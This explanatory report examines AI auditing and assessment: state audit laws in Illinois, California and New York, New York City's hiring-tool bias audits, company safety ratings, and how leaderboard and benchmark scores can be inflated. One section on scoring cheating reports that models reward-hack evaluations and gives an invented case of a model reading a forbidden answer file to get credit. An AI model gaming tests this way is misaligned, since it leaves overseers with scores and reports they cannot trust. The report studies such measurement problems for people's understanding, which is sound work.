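The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. It may make the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are understandable for material that could help a thief or an attacker, but they slow the work, and an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to show later how they reached a conclusion. The law covers materials but does not expressly mention access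 to the models or interviews with staff, and an auditor and a company could disagree about what is "reasonably necessary".

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so it cannot veto publication as OpenAI can under its contracts with its assessors. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

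The emergency management agency and the Attorney General can ask for access to the report, but the permitted redactions apply to their copy too. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, but the audit rules don't explain how. Officials who see only the redacted version may not be able to tell when the company has blacked out too much and they should object.

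The report must describe any material deviation from the law and, where appropriate, recommend improvements. The audit rules don't require the company to follow the recommendations or withdraw a model, but a bad report can give the Attorney General a reason to act. According to Latham & Watkins, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest companies the duty covers, which have revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It would have little effect on the largest developers, which would probably worry more about bad publicity.

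The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The audit rules do not require a company to change auditors periodically, and they do not stop an auditor from taking a job with the company the month after signing the report.

### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about the people who assess AI systems. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to work out by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026, reproduces the final text). The agency must consider the auditors' expertise, their conflicts of interest and whether the companies they assess control them. Auditors may charge those companies market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result.

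In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office called the bill a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The framework is for assessors, and the bill explicitly does not require developers to engage one. A developer might still do so to prepare for a lawsuit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This seems a sound compromise because it gives developers some reason to seek an audit without giving them immunity.

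AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs under California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to examine their own work, and bars anyone who held a responsible job in the area under audit from taking part for 12 months after leaving that job. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way. The final law dropped an earlier version's requirement that they also wait 12 months after the audit before joining the client, so an auditor who hopes to work there has a reason to favour it.

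The law's best rule requires the auditor's report to list anything within the scope that the auditor didn't examine and any serious gaps in the evidence or access. In the biological weapons example, a missing record of the earlier run with better tools would belong on that list, if the auditor knew to ask for it. But the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to show it to anyone. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the law's rules on reports and independence.

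California's main law on frontier developers does not require audits either, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. The state has arranged to license auditors but so far requires little auditing. There is some logic in this order, because if California had required audits first, developers might have hired the cheapest auditors, and the state would have had no way to bar bad ones from practice. The new laws will do less for the public if California never requires the audits.

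### New York's missing audit and the federal proposals

New York nearly required outside audits before Illinois did. The original RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the report. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had agreed to amendments that brought the bill closer to California's law. The amendments removed the audit requirement and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

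New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. According to Davis Polk, an office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and share enforcement with the state's Attorney General. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. As a financial regulator, the department is used to examining reluctant companies, and the law gives it broad power to make rules, but its officials will still start from summaries the developers wrote.

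California's working group on AI policy had recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but California and New York both left them out of their laws. Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit, because an auditor needs criteria and "unreasonable risk" would have been difficult to apply. Illinois avoided this problem by having auditors check compliance with the company's own framework, which is easier to audit but lets the company set most of the criteria.

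Federal law requires no audits of frontier developers. A bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would require large developers to hire auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees, according to DLA Piper. This would combine Illinois's audit requirement with California's control over who may perform audits, though developers would still choose among the licensed firms. The FRONTIER Act is another federal proposal.

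The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company faces no penalty simply for breaking its promises under it. But if a company writes a voluntary commitment into its Illinois safety framework, whether from the accord or from an agreement with outside evaluators, state law requires the company to keep that commitment for as long as it stays in the framework. From 2028, an auditor will check whether the company is keeping it.

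Illinois has also planned for a possible federal law. A developer may comply with a federal law instead of the state's only if Illinois has recognised it as equivalent. One condition for recognition is that the federal law requires independent third-party audits at least as strict as the state's, so a law based on self-assessment would not qualify. Congress could still override the Illinois law despite this clause.

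## Bias audits with published results in New York City

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool.

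### Which tools count

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers screening as well as final decisions, so software that only picks people for interview can need an audit. The tool must use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking, tag or recommendation. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gave that phrase a narrow meaning in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law applies only if the employer does one of three things with the tool's output:

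- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgment.

Suppose two companies buy the same program for scoring CVs and use the scores to help choose whom to interview. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 40% of the weight, more than experience or a written test, which get 30% each. The second doesn't need one because it gives the score and experience 40% each and the test 20%, and never lets the score overrule anything else. An applicant would see no difference between the two.

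Each New York employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and one that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. Canadian departments also answer the questions that set their own systems' impact levels, but they have to publish their answers.

In the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one consultant objected that the law could unintentionally cover "virtually any test". This was a reason to limit the law, because employers have long used scored tests and requiring an AI auditor for all of them would be odd. A definition that listed types of software would have addressed the objection without making coverage depend on each employer's account of how its recruiters decide.

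### The auditor and the data

An independent auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and must never have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor (the company that sells the tool), or have a significant financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool for its customers, but each employer remains responsible for having a valid audit.

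The auditor works from records that employers and vendors supply. These should normally be "historical data", meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. Test data is anything else, such as invented applications. The rules allow different data depending on how long the employer has used the tool:

| Employer's situation | Pooled records from several employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|
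| Has never used the tool | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it, but has too few records for a statistically significant audit | Allowed if the employer adds its own records | Allowed |
| Has enough records of its own | Allowed if the employer adds its own records | Not allowed |

The department sets no standard for test data and no minimum number of records. The auditor decides whether there are enough records. The summary must explain where the data came from and why the auditor used test data.

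Pooling applicant data gives small employers a usable sample, but it can hide a problem at one employer. If an employer adds 200 applicants to a pool of 10,000, the tool could treat women badly in that employer's jobs with little effect on the overall result. The employers in a pool don't have to be hiring for the same kind of work.

Nobody may guess an applicant's race or sex to fill gaps in the records. This avoids errors, but the audit leaves out everyone who didn't state their race or sex. The summary must include the number of people left out.

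The rules also give the auditor a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect or how to interpret it. One auditor could examine the software closely while another did little more than calculate ratios from a spreadsheet, and both audits could satisfy the law.

### Calculating the impact ratio

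The main result of the audit is an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 120 of the men and 45 of the women for interview.

- The men's selection rate is 120 ÷ 400 = 30%.
- The women's selection rate is 45 ÷ 200 = 22.5%.
- The women's impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75.

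The men's ratio is 1 because men have the highest selection rate. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

American regulators often compare such figures with the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold, but would have reached 0.8 if the tool had selected three more women. A tool with no tendency to favour either sex would produce a gap at least this wide by chance about one time in twenty. The ratio doesn't show this uncertainty, but a statistician could estimate it from the number of applicants and the selection rates, which the employer must post.

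For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores differ elsewhere in the range. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 of those are men, women are selected at one-ninth of the men's rate.

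### What the ratio leaves out

The audit doesn't have to examine whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but it would usually get excellent impact ratios in a large sample.

The law doesn't require audits to cover age or disability. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, the federal employment regulator's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. A tool like that could still show good ratios for sex and race in a New York audit.

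The auditor may also leave a group out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This is reasonable for a group of five people, since one decision would change the ratio a lot. But because the limit is a percentage, an auditor could leave out a group of 900 in a pool of 50,000 applicants, even though 900 people are enough for a useful calculation. The summary must still include the auditor's justification and the group's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the missing ratio themselves.

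Missing answers are harder to correct for. Suppose the tool had selected 54 of the 200 women, for a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 women had not stated their sex and the tool had rejected them all, the women's true rate would be 54 out of 250. With the men's rate still at 30%, the ratio would fall to 0.72. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) accounted for missing demographic data in *Auditing the Audits* and found that many tools with published audits could be in breach of the four-fifths rule.

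### No passing score

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio or require an employer to do anything about a low one. The city's example audit, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could post it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

A fixed passing score would have had problems too. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and small samples can fall on the wrong side of it by chance. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 may also be fairer than the recruiters it replaced, but no law requires anyone to publish the recruiters' ratios.

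Publishing a bad result can cost an employer more than publishing nothing. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.75 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, and the law offers it no protection in return. An employer that posts nothing risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. *Null Compliance* notes that discrimination cases can cost much more than these fines. An employer that expects a bad ratio therefore has good reason to decide that its recruiters don't give the score the most weight.

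### What researchers found on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have used them only in ways the law doesn't cover. Others may not have heard of the law, may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have completed an audit and kept it private. The students may also have missed some pages, and employers can email the notices instead of posting them. The researchers called this "null compliance," meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

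Gerchick and colleagues found that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the published audit reports were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat demographic groups fairly evenly, but the same pattern would appear if employers with low ratios didn't post them. Nobody outside those companies has the data to tell which explanation is right.

Gerchick and colleagues searched longer, for hundreds of hours, and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although over 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since tracking software doesn't necessarily score applicants and some of the companies may not hire in New York. Still, it would be surprising if only 2% of them used a tool the law was meant to cover.

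The city has no central register of audits, so the researchers had to look through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers and auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool has improved. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers could check the data they had taken from it.

Auditors have also had trouble. In late 2023, researchers from two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, studied the new system. Their paper, *Auditing Work* (2024), draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed, and feared that the loose rules would let bad actors choose favourable data. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these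 problems are, but the law brings auditors business, so they had little reason to invent faults in it.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

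The department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Some might prove harmless on investigation, but the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it could easily have missed real violations.

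All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. Even the Comptroller's closer check of them could therefore reveal little about employers that had published none, where the most serious violations are likely to be.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call handling would help, but applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it.

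The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly audits and get more technical advice. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Its claim to have seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance is weak support for its position, because a department that waits for complaints, and loses most of them, would see little evidence even if many employers broke the law.

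Sources disagree over what the department could have done. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement, which the department rarely used. The department can at least read companies' websites without waiting for a complaint, as it did with the 32 companies.

### Changes in 2026

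The department has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), in September he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The department has also warned companies about algorithms that harm workers. Its biggest success so far, a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay and came under different laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

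National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes different approaches in other states. Connecticut's new law, whose rules on hiring tools take effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires employers to disclose the tools instead of auditing them. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. But Illinois doesn't require employers to publish bias audits, so a rejected applicant may struggle to show that a tool has such an effect.

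New York's data scientists should be able to catch more faults in the audits that employers publish. They will have a harder time with employers that publish nothing, because the requirement for an independent auditor has no effect on a company that decides the law doesn't apply to it. To make that decision easier to check, the city could require every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to file a short statement of whether it has had an audit and, if not, why the law doesn't cover it. Officials could then pick some of the employers that claim to be exempt at random and ask to see how their recruiters use the scores.

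## Public ratings and benchmark scores

Raters often score AI companies that refuse to cooperate, so these companies find it harder to avoid public scrutiny than New York employers, who can decide that the bias audit law doesn't cover them. But the raters rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a low score can mean that a company does little about safety or only that it publishes little.

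### How raters score companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, grades nine companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies disclose about their main models, from training data to economic effects. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept promises they made in 2023 and 2024, such as protecting their model weights from theft.

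| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | White House study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public sources and a company survey | Reports that companies write for the index, or the team's own research | Companies' public documents |
| Scoring | Experts give letter grades | The team scores 100 indicators | Researchers give 1 or 0 on 30 indicators |
| If a company says nothing | Experts grade it on public sources | The team may research it | It scores 0 on that indicator |

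For the Safety Index, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. An expert can therefore give a serious failure more weight than it would have on a checklist, but two experts can also weigh the same evidence quite differently. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split panel.

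In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The letter grades depend partly on rounding. On the usual American scale, a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0, and the institute's table appears to round down. Rounding to the nearest grade would give xAI and DeepSeek a D-, and only Mistral would fail. OpenAI's grade is a C in the report's table but a C+ in its text.

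The other two ratings use checklists, which are easier to verify but still involve judgment. Two researchers independently scored companies on the White House commitments and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, compared with about half if they had guessed at random. The whole group then discussed the disagreements. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which gets 0% for protecting model weights in the text but 100% in the detailed results. This discrepancy changes the average for that commitment from 17% to 23%.

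Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but CRFM also changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, so the fall doesn't measure how much less the companies disclosed. Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

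### When a company doesn't answer

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and they took the bottom four places. Not responding hurts a company's grade because the experts learn nothing about practices it keeps private, and because one of the 37 indicators is whether it completed the survey. Three of the four companies also have no published safety framework, so not responding can't explain all of the low grades.

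Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, even though Alibaba's letter grade is at least as good as Z.ai's in all six areas. The unpublished decimal scores behind the letters must have put Z.ai ahead, and credit for answering the survey could easily account for a gap that small.

A company's answer may not be very informative either. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies had commissioned independent tests of a model before release. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) chose "yes", but explained that it intended to share the model with certain organisations and preferred not to name them. xAI answered "no", which looks worse but is more useful to an expert. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and says it "must assume official reports are truthful".

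The Transparency Index team contacted 23 companies in 2025, and 30% agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. The team researched six others itself, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, using an AI agent to help find documents. The remaining ten got no score. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, according to Wan and colleagues. Open companies may be more willing to take part, but writing the report also leads companies to disclose more. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in their reports. This is a benefit of asking companies for evidence, even if doing so makes the scores harder to compare.

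Wang and colleagues used only what companies had already published. If they found no adequate document, the company scored 0, whether it had broken the commitment or kept it privately. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and get no credit for them. The rule does treat every company alike, and it gives companies a reason to publish.

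### How weights change a ranking

Google scored 77% in the White House study and Microsoft scored 73%, because Google satisfied 23 of the 30 indicators and Microsoft 22. But the indicators belong to eight commitments, and some commitments have many more indicators than others.

| Commitment | Indicators | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking its own models to find faults ("red-teaming") | 3 | 2 | 1 |
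| Sharing information | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Marking AI-generated sound and pictures | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score if indicators count equally** | | **77%** | **73%** |
| **Score if commitments count equally** | | **72%** | **74%** |

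Microsoft scores higher than Google if every commitment counts equally. Each indicator on rewarding outsiders is then worth 6.3% of the total (half of one-eighth), while each indicator on public reporting is worth 1.8% (one-seventh of one-eighth). If every indicator counts equally instead, each is worth 3.3%. Counting commitments equally therefore gives more weight to Microsoft's better record on rewards and less to Google's better record on reporting.

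The first method is less neutral than it looks. It treats all the indicators alike, but the researchers took them from the White House's wording, and public reporting has seven mainly because the White House listed more things to report. Public reporting therefore counts more than three times as much as rewarding people who find faults, though nobody decided that it mattered that much more. I'd ignore a gap of a few points in any of these rankings unless it remains under a different reasonable choice of weights.

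### Disclosure and safety

The Transparency Index and the White House study mostly measure how much evidence a company has made public, so the company with the top score does not necessarily have the safest products. IBM has the highest score in the history of the Transparency Index, but it got no points for red-teaming in the White House study because the researchers found no adequate public evidence of it by the end of 2024. Both scores could be fair, but neither measures how often IBM's models cause harm.

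Disclosure can conflict with safety. A company that protected its weights extremely well but refused to describe the protections, in case a thief read the description, would score zero. Conversely, 14 of the 16 companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they don't make models that produce either.

In Wang and colleagues' White House study, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct contradicted them, and they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues". A reader who saw only the point would get the wrong impression.

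The Safety Index gets closer to measuring safety because one of its areas covers outside safety test results and harm that products have reportedly caused. xAI failed in this area after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors. But the index also includes companies' political positions, such as whether they have endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still test its models carefully.

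Developers deserve some credit for disclosing evidence, since outsiders can find mistakes only in evidence they can see. But the ratings would mislead fewer people if their headlines used the phrase "published evidence of safety" instead of "safety".

### Choosing the best of many private tests

Model scores seem more objective than company grades, because a program or a crowd marks the answers. The developer may still be able to choose which results the public sees.

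On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images.

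Choosing the best score inflates a rating even when all the versions are identical. Each rating reflects the model's true strength plus some luck in who voted. If luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will come out about 20 points too high on average. In general, for two or more versions whose ratings involve any luck:

expected value of the highest rating > expected value of a single rating

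In a test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to a leaderboard. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the Arena, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the results don't show that their ratings differ. It also objected to a simulation in the paper, in which the gain depends on the assumed variation between versions. The paper puts that gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of the votes against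 an equal opponent from 50% to about 52%. It says this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

LMArena is probably right that the gain from luck alone is small once a model has thousands of votes. But the versions a developer tests usually differ, and more votes don't remove a real difference. LMArena thinks testing several versions is good, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. The top version may also owe its score to a style that Arena's visitors like. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's reply didn't address the unpublished scores, which would have shown how well a developer's models usually do.

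Private testing also gives developers data about what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of the Arena's data. When they trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

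Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which submits models to the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard. LMArena says that any developer could test models privately and that Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could ask for them.

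The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let developers test several versions of a model and withdraw them, and Arena gives the results of anonymous tests only to the developer. If the developer then releases a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct most of the advantage from choosing a version that scored well by luck, but readers still don't learn how many versions the developer tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

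### One model, two test set-ups

The same model can get very different scores on a benchmark even when the benchmark's owner runs every test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model copes with unfamiliar game-like environments. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference in scores came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its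 reasoning setting turned off.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%. Many reports compared this with the 7.8% scored by the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that it published the same faulty comparison. The comparison exaggerated Astra's improvement, which is still very large in the Standard harness.

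OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) makes a reasonable case that the official set-up understated what Sol could do. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, while Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's own harness.

The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing models from several companies, but the 99.9% figure matters more to someone worried about misuse, because a capable attacker would use whatever software works best. ARC Prize published both results with their costs, which let TNW find the error.

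### How to score cheating

METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 roughly halved when METR disallowed reward hacking. In June 2026, METR reported three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating.

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. A model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 legitimately, fails 30, and gets credit for the other 20 by finding the expected answers in a file it wasn't supposed to open.

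- If cheating counts as success, the model scores 70%.
- If cheating counts as failure, it scores 50%.
- If the assessor leaves out the 20 tasks, it scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

Counting the 20 tasks as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have completed some of them honestly if it hadn't found the file. Leaving them out assumes those tasks were about as hard as the rest, which is doubtful if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck. Publishing all three figures makes the choice visible, but the assessor should also publish the number of cheating attempts. A company deciding whether to give the model access to its computers may care more about that number than any of the scores.

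### Remedies and their limits

Benchmark owners keep some questions hidden so that developers can't train a model on the answers, but this also prevents outsiders from checking those questions for mistakes or bias. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who conceal part of their method. Developers may still see the hidden questions if the model runs on their computers, because the questions have to be sent there. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey that it could avoid keeping outside testers' questions and the model's replies on request, but that this wasn't always technically possible before release.

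When a benchmark's owner runs the test, as ARC Prize did with Astra, the developer can't quietly discard a bad run unless the owner's rules allow it. Arena, for example, collected all the votes itself but let developers withdraw private versions. The owner also has to know that it tested the model customers will get. For some early releases, Arena requires the developer to confirm this in writing, which is weaker than technical proof.

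Readers should also know who paid for a benchmark and which developers saw the questions or the results before everyone else. Raters can disclose their own conflicts too. Wan and colleagues state that one of them, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished the scores, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. The review helps more than the disclosure alone, because a reader who knows only about the job can't tell whether or how much to adjust Google's score. Disclosures of data access should include how much data each developer received. Arena says that it shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, but Singh and colleagues had to estimate the amounts.

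An assessor can prevent many arguments by deciding before a test how many attempts to allow, which harness to use and how to treat cheating, and by promising to publish the result. Arena does part of this for public models, since nobody can stop a test once it has begun. The rules may still be flawed, as OpenAI argued about ARC Prize's harness, or a new model may cheat in a way nobody foresaw. In either case, the assessor should first publish the result under the original rules, then add any other result with a label explaining what changed.

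## What assessors can see and how much assurance it gives

An assessor who sets the rules of a test in advance still depends on the developer for access to the system. Some assessors can only type questions into the finished product, while others can read the model's reasoning, retrain the model, or interview the staff who decided to release it. Two assessors may therefore both report "no evidence of danger" after examining very different things.

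### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that assessors need more than the ability to ask a model questions. It takes most of its terms for types of access from software testing. With black-box access, an assessor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and lets the assessor train it further. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built and uses the model.

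| What the assessor gets | Claims it can help to test | Claims it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | The model fails on these questions | The model never fails |
| Chains of thought (the working a model writes before it answers) | The model reached its answer by a shortcut | The written working is a complete account of how the model reached its answer |
| Weights and internals | The safeguards survive retraining and the strongest known attacks | The company follows its own rules |
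| Training checkpoints (copies saved during training) and data | A fix changed the model's behaviour; the data contained the test's answers | The company will use the model safely |
| Company documents and staff | The company followed its release procedure and published all its tests | The model lacks a dangerous ability |

Authors use the labels "black-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues class access to chains of thought as grey-box in one table, but include it in "black-box" access for their lowest grade of audit. An assessor's report should therefore list what the assessor received. Casper and colleagues likewise conclude that readers need to know what access and methods the auditors used to interpret an audit properly.

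### What queries alone can't show

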